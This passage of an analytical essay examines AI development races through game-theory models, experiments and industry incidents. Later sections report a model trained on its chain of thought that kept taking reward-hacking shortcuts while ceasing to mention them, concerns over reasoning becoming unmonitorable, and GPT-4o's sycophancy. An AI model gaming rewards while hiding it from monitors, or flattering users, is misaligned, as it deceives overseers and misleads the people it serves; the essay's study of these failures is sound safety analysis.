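Researchers disagree about whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the United States and China are rationally minimising the alignment tax to gain speed, and cites AI companies that shut down their safety teams. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is always the better choice. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The closures are weak evidence for either side, because a company that doubts the danger may close its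 safety team even without pressure from rivals.

### How much safety a lead can buy

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. If the team wins the race, its AI succeeds with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. Each team also has a capability c, and the team with the highest c − s wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. For example, an enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

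Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by D.

1. The leader chooses a safety level s.
2. The rival can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to it.
3. If the rival stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the rival.
4. The rival therefore overtakes whenever s − D > (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s > D/e.

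So the leader can afford safety of at most D/e, or full safety if D is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving the rival a reason to overtake, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and would prefer a 30 per cent chance of success to a defeat that it values at zero. If enmity is 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5, which reduces the chance of disaster to 50 per cent. The rival would then get 0.3 from overtaking and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from staying behind, so it has no reason to overtake.

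A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the progress a developer gives up to be fully safe. Reducing the alignment tax therefore has the same effect as lengthening the lead. If full safety meant giving up half as much progress, the same lead would count as 0.4, and a leader facing an enmity of 0.4 could be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Suppose no team knows even its own capability, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is worth εse/μ. The cut also costs it ε/n, because it might have won anyway and now runs a greater risk. The two balance at s = μ/(en). With three teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

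| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 67% | 17% |
| Only their own capability | 75% | 58% |
| Everyone's capabilities | 75% | 46% |

A leader that knows a rival is close also knows that it must cut safety to stay ahead. Ignorance removes that pressure.

Taken literally, the formula D/e is too pessimistic about today's developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level in late 2026, so D was close to zero, and under the formula neither company should have been able to take any safety precautions. Yet Anthropic has paid to run its Constitutional Classifiers. Developers evidently have reasons for caution that the model leaves out, though those filters are a much smaller commitment than months of delay.

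The model also represents precaution in general, which a team can take in any amount. Suppose instead that a known technique works only as a whole, and that skipping it leaves a risk r. A rival that could overtake the leader by skipping the technique would get 1 − r from doing so and 1 − e from letting the leader win safely, so it would skip the technique only if its enmity, e, exceeded r. With an enmity of 0.4 and a risk of 50 per cent, it would rather let the leader win, so the leader could use the technique in full even with a tiny lead. This is again an assurance game, because the leader must still expect its rival to use the technique. But if developers can use half the technique and save half the time, they are again under pressure to reduce safety slightly.

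Bova and colleagues used the model to study a pledge by every company to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge makes losing less bad, which lowers the effective enmity. If the winner gave away half its profits, and companies considered the donation 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.4 would fall to 0.4 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.25. A leader with a lead of 0.2 could then choose safety of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The calculation assumes that every company makes the pledge and that the winner keeps it.

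### Cheaper computation and the safety tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include the safety tax explicitly. Developers in their model buy computation and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's performance p raises its chance of winning, and its safety level s gives the odds that it avoids causing a disaster:

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

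Here Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computation used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that computation is, and α and β measure how strongly the results respond to more of it. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Jensen and colleagues interpret a high θ as a large safety tax.

The effect of cheaper computation depends on θ. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 16 per cent, because the added performance lowers the odds more than the added safety work raises them. With θ at 0.5, the odds rise by 19 per cent. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computation lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller.

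Jensen and colleagues also considered giving one developer cheaper computation than its rivals. A large enough subsidy can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, since the favoured developer no longer has serious competition and can spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy may intensify the race without ending it, which can reduce overall safety even if the favoured developer is slightly more cautious than its rivals. They found all these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values, and did not prove them in general.

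In this model, a new alignment technique would raise A, lower θ, or both, and developers would then decide how much to spend on safety. When θ is low, developers stay careful even if they are evenly matched, because safety hardly reduces performance. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. The model therefore supports the optimists if a known solution is cheap and scales well, and the pessimists if safety becomes much harder as performance rises.

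### Safer research and faster races

Developers might adopt a technique and then go faster because of the added safety. Gan (2026) estimated the size of this effect for three equal labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, the race begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, while 5 per cent always goes to safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

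In one model, three racing labs use half their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint value, they use 0.06 per cent for capability research and finish in 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 per cent.

The difference comes from how much safety each month of delay must buy before labs accept it. Gan adds up the danger over the whole race as a cumulative hazard H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). (The e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers H by at least

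Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival helps a lab to win, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825. Under the common rule, the labs accept a month of delay that lowers H by only 0.0025, or 33 times less. They count the danger to all three labs, and delaying together costs none of them its place in the race.

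In Gan's model, requiring extra safety work without limiting speed still leaves a high risk of catastrophe. If every lab had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, racing labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, using all the remaining power. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent if a common rule also governed speed. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to lower risk without slowing the race.

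A better technique resembles an increase in how much safety knowledge each month of research produces.

| Yield of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at the old speed | Chance once the labs adjust |
|---|---|---|
| As at present | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% |

In these cases, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain, a substantial loss that still leaves most of the benefit. This loss would matter much less for a technique that worked completely, because going faster would add little danger.

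The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent danger at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The racing outcome is therefore an assumption, and the model's results are the comparisons with it. These results change with the inputs. If the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

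The labs in Gan's model also cannot refuse to do safety research. The model is mostly about general caution over speed. It helps estimate what adopting a technique would achieve, but it doesn't directly show whether a lab would adopt one that slowed it down.

### When developers can respond to each other

The labs in Gan's model choose their research shares once and keep them. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast their capability grows at any time, from a complete pause up to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, below 1. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a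 smaller rate β as its rival's rises.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which tied firms stay at the safety threshold and advance only as fast as it does. The result depends on the effective hazard λ, a single constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold as costly as it really is. When firms respond only to their current positions, there are three cases:

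- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A much smaller danger is then enough to sustain pacing, because a firm gives up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up.

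The middle case, between the two limits, works like the assurance game. Both firms would do better if both paced, but a firm that slows down alone can lose its lead to a rival that keeps racing. In one numerical example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing immediately.

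Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a rival can see a firm's progress only after a lag L. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. If the danger is high, firms can sustain pacing at any lag. If it is intermediate, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough, and if it is low, they cannot sustain it at all. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having outside evaluators work inside the company.

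Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually increases danger, but in their model teams choose a safety level only once. A team that knows a rival is close knows how far it must cut safety, and nobody can respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can resume racing when they discover that a rival has sped up, so each has a reason not to cheat. The case for openness therefore seems stronger when a race lasts more than one round, as it does for real developers, who release models repeatedly and watch one another closely.

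This model could represent a known solution as a sudden rise in the safety threshold to the level of the most capable systems. But every firm below the threshold is automatically safe, so no firm has to pay for the technique or decide whether to use it. Fudenberg and Koh's model therefore covers whether firms would wait for alignment research to catch up, but not whether they would use the technique once it was ready.

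### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 participants online and paired them as competing companies in a simple race. Every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

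The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The rules create different games at different levels of risk. Suppose each player had to choose either safe or unsafe development for a whole race of nine rounds, the average length. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, two safe players would average 59 units each, while a player who chose unsafe development against a safe rival would average about 49. Against an unsafe rival, safe development would bring only about 5 units and unsafe development about 27. Each player would therefore do best by matching the rival's choice, which makes this an assurance game. With a maximum risk of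 10 per cent, unsafe development would bring more units whatever the rival chose.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent group later.

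Looking for other patterns, they found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. When participants had just played safe and were level with their rival, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Position in the race also seemed to matter. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, and being behind increased them.

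The evidence that players responded to a rival's last move is stronger than the evidence that they responded to falling behind. The effect of position was barely statistically significant and lost significance when the analysis left out participants' first choices. For people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Both findings came from exploratory analysis, and each player's moves depended on everything that had happened earlier, so neither establishes cause and effect.

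The safe option in this game is similar to a known alignment technique because it removes the added risk for that round but clearly reduces the player's speed and income. However, an unsafe choice endangers only the player who makes it, so the experiment can't show whether people would be more careful if their choice could also destroy their rival's company or harm the public. Online participants may also behave differently from executives, who have lawyers, investors and months to decide.

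Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

The models also responded to different things. The best predictor of unsafe choices was the rival's previous move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human developers in this kind of experiment, because the result depends on which model the researcher chooses.

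Some models may also fail to follow the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave it the correct arithmetic for each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, with the rules and payoffs unchanged.

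## Why a developer might leave an affordable technique unused

According to premise 3, neither a developer's caution nor its customers' preferences offset the pressure of competition. Caution is most likely to prevail when the technique has a small alignment tax, because the developer then gives up little to its rivals by adopting it. But such a technique can still be awkward to use, and companies sometimes fail to carry out even the precautions they have chosen.

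### Pressure and inconvenience

In a public question session in 2021, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, suggested that an AI company will build aligned models if the pressure on it to use reliable alignment techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them. Leaders and employees can both apply this pressure, as they do when companies spend money on animal welfare or on reducing environmental damage.

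Job candidates can add to the pressure on a developer to adopt a technique. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic, the company he runs, because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this pressure but worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. The pressure would still work as long as rivals believed that recruits cared. However, Amodei reports only that other companies became interested, which may fall well short of adoption.

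*Inconvenience* means the organisational obstacles that remain even when a technique's alignment tax is small. The Redwood researcher gave several examples:

- The technique may require unfamiliar tools. Suppose that developers had to write their training code in Haskell, a programming language in which it is harder to make mistakes than in Python. Machine learning isn't fundamentally harder in Haskell, but the existing software libraries are in Python, and a company would be extremely reluctant to do all the tedious work of switching.
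- It may involve a more complicated process with more parts.
- It may depend on work that the company does badly or dislikes. The researcher had the impression that machine-learning specialists find it annoying to deal with the people who label data, and so make too little use of methods that need them.
- It may require a capable and independent red team, a group that tries to make the system fail, and managers who take its concerns seriously.

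The spread of training on human feedback since InstructGPT suggests that companies can overcome some of these obstacles, but this training also made the models more useful. Companies would need more pressure from another source to adopt an equally awkward technique that brought no commercial benefit.

Nobody can measure pressure and inconvenience on a common scale, so the rule can't predict what a particular company will do. It is more useful for working out why a company has not used a technique, which matters because the remedy depends on the cause.

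### Indifference, inconvenience and cost

The Redwood researcher imagined three reasons why a company might not use an excellent existing technique. One was that the company didn't care. The researcher would have found this rather surprising, and thought that people worried about AI could persuade almost all the companies to take fairly easy steps, especially by devoting a large share of their resources to influencing a few decisions. This was a personal judgement about the companies of 2021, before some of today's developers, such as xAI, existed.

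Another possibility was that the company cared somewhat but found the technique too inconvenient. The researcher thought applied alignment research existed in large part to prevent this, since it can turn a promising method into one that ordinary engineers can use.

The remaining possibility was that the technique was not competitive, meaning that it reduced performance too much or made training too expensive. Even strong pressure might then fail to get it adopted, although enough pressure could in principle make the whole world use it. The researcher did not say whether inconvenience or lack of competitiveness was the more likely obstacle.

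A safety measure that requires little sacrifice now can later require developers to give up performance. Developers can check on a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought, which requires little sacrifice as long as the model reasons in text. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI planned to give its Astra model recurrent depth, a technique that lets it reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some changes to a model's architecture improve its reasoning when it writes nothing down. The researchers used imperfect indirect measures, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. If so, a company that wanted to keep its models' reasoning readable might have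 to give up some performance, and better tools alone would not remove that tradeoff.

### After the decision to adopt

The Redwood researcher's rule treats a company as if it made a single choice. Arnold (2023), in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, considers what happens after a company's leaders choose a plan. In his example, the company uses weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, increases capabilities gradually, and pauses if the next system would be too dangerous. He assumes the plan can work technically and asks whether the company would carry it out.

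Employees who don't believe in the danger may evade safety procedures or do only enough to appear compliant. Their attitude is understandable, because many security procedures achieve little and some engineers have had bad experiences with excessive testing. If the company pauses, employees who disagree can leave and continue the work at a less careful employer. Those who stay may fear for their jobs, which makes managers reluctant even to discuss a pause.

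A known solution would remove part of this difficulty, since the company would no longer have to invent its own safety methods. But if the solution added several months to each model's development, managers would still have to find other work for the product teams and persuade them that the delay was worthwhile.

Arnold uses hospitals to show how slowly an organisation can change. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals, reported a large fall in serious safety events after eight years of changes to its management and culture. Arnold is unsure how far to trust such reports. If this one is right, the improvement took years even though hospital staff can see the harm mistakes cause and badly want to prevent it.

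His other comparison is with laboratories that study dangerous microbes. A former laboratory worker told him that the rules are strict, but workers generally put as little effort into safety as they can get away with, and laboratory leaders argue for the lowest safety classification they can justify. This is only one person's account, but it describes an easy way to weaken a rule without openly breaking it.

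A company could similarly *dilute* an alignment technique by keeping its name and dropping its demanding parts. It might leave out the independent red team, for example, and still truthfully announce that it uses a version of the method. Release deadlines make this more tempting, because once the launch date is set, the remaining safety work may be the easiest thing to cut.

A safety practice can be delayed until after a model's release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google published a key safety document weeks after the model came out, when customers were already using it, and that an expert on AI governance called the document "meager". This doesn't show that Google skipped any tests, or that a deadline caused the delay.

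Companies could also scale back their plans for future alignment research. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both intend to have AI systems do much of that research. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* questions whether the companies will devote the necessary resources to it. They could use the same AI systems to improve their products instead.

### An accepted practice that failed by accident

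OpenAI and Anthropic both try not to train their models on what the models write in their chains of thought. If training penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down. Keeping the written reasoning away from the program that grades the model's work is a simple precaution, but both companies have failed to take it at least once.

A training run at Google shows why the precaution matters. The run was small and not part of any production model, but it put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words associated with shortcuts to a high score fell by 61 per cent during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning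 them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned ones by the end (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving.

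Anthropic accidentally trained on the written reasoning of some of its main models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the grader in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which had already been affected by a separate, much smaller error of the same kind.

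Redwood Research guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this problem. It estimates that a few hours' work would have revealed the larger error, and that one person could have produced a fairly reliable way to prevent it in a couple of weeks. The first estimate is plausible because, with 8 per cent of episodes affected, a check of 100 random episodes would include at least one affected episode 99.98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰), although the person checking would have to know what to look for.

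In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built an automated system to look for it and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI's account, reports no clear damage but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. So a company can believe it is following a precaution, and convince well-informed outsiders that it is, while some of its training runs violate it.

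Secrecy makes such failures harder to assess. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the added concern about the affected models. The remaining risk was hard to bound because that required knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. An outsider trying to tell whether a company had diluted an alignment technique would probably face similar limits.

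These errors may make the danger for a known solution look greater than it is. Anthropic relied little on written reasoning when it assessed its models' risks, and Redwood Research thinks the company takes more care over the central parts of its safety plan. A known solution would surely be one of those parts, but it would probably also be much more complicated than hiding some text from a grader, with more steps that could go wrong unnoticed.

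### Whether careful work is enough

In his second essay on pacing AI development, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Whether they lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

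Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts the theory without arguing for it. He also thinks Amodei has to hold it, because Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while competing at the frontier makes sense only if good work and moderate caution are enough.

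The criticism is weaker if a known solution exists. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, but a known solution is adequate by definition. Most of the remaining danger would then come from companies that didn't use the technique or used it badly, so Amodei would be right that execution matters a great deal. That is reassuring only if companies execute well, and the training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence that they don't always do so.

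### Leaders who fear a catastrophe

Optimists can reply that the people who run AI companies have their own reasons to adopt a cheap solution. A catastrophe could kill them and their families, and it would ruin their companies. Suppose a technique costs a company 1 per cent of its value and removes a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that would destroy it. Even a leader who cared only about the company would use the technique, because the company would keep 99 per cent of its value for certain instead of 95 per cent on average.

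Some leaders do say they are afraid. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. These statements are weak evidence that leaders would adopt expensive measures, because a leader gives up much less by supporting a slowdown for everyone than by slowing down alone. They are better evidence about inexpensive measures, which a worried leader could adopt without waiting for anyone else.

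Karpf doubts that the public should rely on such leaders. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei published the first essay, and he argues that new technologies tend to develop in whatever direction makes money. Mowshowitz is less dismissive but finds that Anthropic only sometimes accepts short-term costs to do the right thing. Both objections are weaker for cheap techniques, because little money is at stake.

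A leader's fear of AI risk is a good reason to expect the company to decide to use an affordable technique that the leader believes works. It is a weaker reason to expect the company to apply the technique in full. Anthropic's leaders had worried about AI risk for years, yet the larger of the company's training errors went unnoticed through three models.

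## Whether customers pay for alignment they cannot see

Even if caution wouldn't lead a developer to pay for alignment, the prospect of winning customers might. Premise 3 is that this incentive would not be enough to offset competitive pressure. Much depends on what customers notice, because they can't reward a quality they can't detect.

### What a buyer can observe

Users notice some faults within seconds, such as when a model ignores half an instruction. Others take much longer to notice. A programmer may accept code that passes every test and discover months later that it is wrong, and a person who asks for advice may never realise that the model was flattering them. The most worrying faults stay hidden until a great deal is at stake. A model might do every ordinary task well and behave badly only in a rare situation, such as when it has a chance to escape its developer's control.

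*User-visible alignment* is the part of a system's good behaviour that customers can notice in ordinary use. That part may shrink as models improve. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022) gives ChatGPT's habit of making up facts, and then defending them when challenged, as an example of misalignment in existing systems. Customers could catch many of those errors by looking them up. They would not notice the same fault in claims that people can't verify, and Christiano expected honesty to become both more important and harder to train once AI systems make such claims.

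Economists call a product a *credence good* if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. Medical treatment is a common example, because a patient who recovers often doesn't know whether the treatment was necessary. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when only the sellers know the quality of what they sell. Buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and then the price.

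Suppose two AI models are identical in daily use, but only one developer has used a known alignment solution. Customers would pay 100 for a year of the aligned model if they could identify it, and 80 for the other because it might one day harm them. The aligned model costs 92 to supply and the other costs 75. If customers believe half the models on sale are aligned, they will pay 90 for either. The developer of the aligned model then loses 2 on each sale, while the other developer earns 15. A developer can cover the cost of an aligned model only if customers believe at least 60 per cent of the models on sale are aligned (80 + 0.6 × 20 = 92).

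Unlike the owner of a used car, AI developers choose the quality of their product, so they may also be tempted to lower it. Even if every model were aligned and sold for 100, one developer could leave out the alignment technique, save 17 on each sale and charge the same price until customers found out.

In this example, customers would pay up to 20 more for alignment because they expect it to reduce the harm to themselves. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the model, and a customer who switched to a safer one would still be exposed to the models everyone else used. Customers would therefore pay much less for alignment than it is worth to society, even if they could see it perfectly.

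### The case that alignment sells

Optimists can reply that an unaligned model is usually a poor product. Developers adopted training on human feedback without any law or agreement requiring it, because customers wanted models that did what they asked.

Rinehart gives a more general reason for optimism. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that nobody knows in advance what will make society safer, so people have to learn by trial and error. Each mistake corrected makes the next one easier to correct. Rinehart argues that competition to release models speeds up this learning, and that engineers can use automated audits such as Petri to check whether a change has helped. He quotes Jan Leike, by then head of alignment at Anthropic, who called Petri's score the first alignment metric the company could "hill-climb on", meaning improve step by step.

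Petri tests for deception and sabotage that customers would rarely encounter, so the fall in its scores suggests that companies are also working on faults their customers can't see. But Rinehart gives no evidence that buyers moved to models with better scores or paid more for them. Worried employees could have caused the same improvement. xAI, which he treats as an exception, competed in the same market, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

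Customers might still pay for hidden alignment by accident, if the technique that provides it also makes a model noticeably better. But the developer may have a more profitable alternative. Suppose a known solution costs 10 per customer and produces visible improvements for which each customer will pay 15, so the developer gains 5 by using it. If a cheaper technique costs 4 and produces visible improvements worth 14, the developer gains 10 by using that instead, and customers cannot see that the alignment is missing. The optimists' argument is therefore strongest if no cheaper technique can make a model seem equally well behaved.

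### Visible and hidden problems

Christiano works on alignment mainly because he thinks misaligned AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a risk he put at 10 to 20 per cent. He separates that problem from the product decisions companies carry out with alignment techniques, such as whether a chatbot will write sexual content or give political opinions. He feared that if companies used the techniques to make extremely cautious and inoffensive models, frustrated users might turn against alignment itself.

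A reader of Christiano's essay replied that this was already happening. Stability AI had delayed its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 to retrain it on data without sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. The new version seemed worse at drawing people, probably because the filter had also removed many harmless pictures of them. A strong backlash followed, and the reader knew of one person who had bought a machine with four high-end chips to train models independently. This is one reader's account, but it illustrates how customers can punish a developer when a precaution makes the product noticeably worse and they don't value its purpose.

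Casper's *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* agreed with Christiano about the danger of a backlash but objected to treating the two kinds of safety work as separate. The two kinds can share methods, but the fact that customers want models that follow instructions is poor evidence that they want to pay for protection against catastrophe.

Wei Dai (2025) draws a related distinction in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A safety problem is *legible* if the company leaders and government policymakers who decide whether to release a system find it obvious or understandable, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai expects them to hold back a system while a legible problem appears unsolved, but thinks they may well release one with unsolved illegible problems.

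Dai concludes from this that solving a legible problem may do little good, or even some harm, because it removes a reason for delay and leaves less time to solve the others. Making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it. Dai also thinks a solution is unlikely to reach released systems while the problem it solves remains obscure to the people in charge. If so, a known solution to a hidden problem might go unused whatever its price. Dai's examples of illegible problems, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, include people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the difficulty of winning an AI race while observing safety constraints.

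A problem can be legible to a company's leaders but invisible to its customers, as when an internal audit reveals a fault that no customer would encounter. The leaders might delay a release because of such a fault, but some readers of Dai's essay doubted that they would. One pointed out that unsolved alignment problems were already obvious, yet nobody in power was moving to halt development. Another worried that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example. If so, the technique that customers did most to reward would have made hidden faults harder to deal with, which would be a serious problem for the optimists.

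### When customers reward the fault

Customers sometimes prefer a model because of a flaw. AI researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily *sycophancy*. In April 2025, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests of behaviour also looked good. The company had researchers studying related problems, but its pre-release checks didn't include a specific test for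 sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these doubts because users liked it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The reversal gives optimists some support. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it promised to let such faults block future releases. But the fault was exaggerated in that update, and a milder version might have drawn no complaints.

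Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that milder flattery was common. They gave 11 leading models 11,587 prompts, mostly requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. The study used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew.

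The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. One of these also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The table gives the change in average ratings when the reply was sycophantic.

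| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
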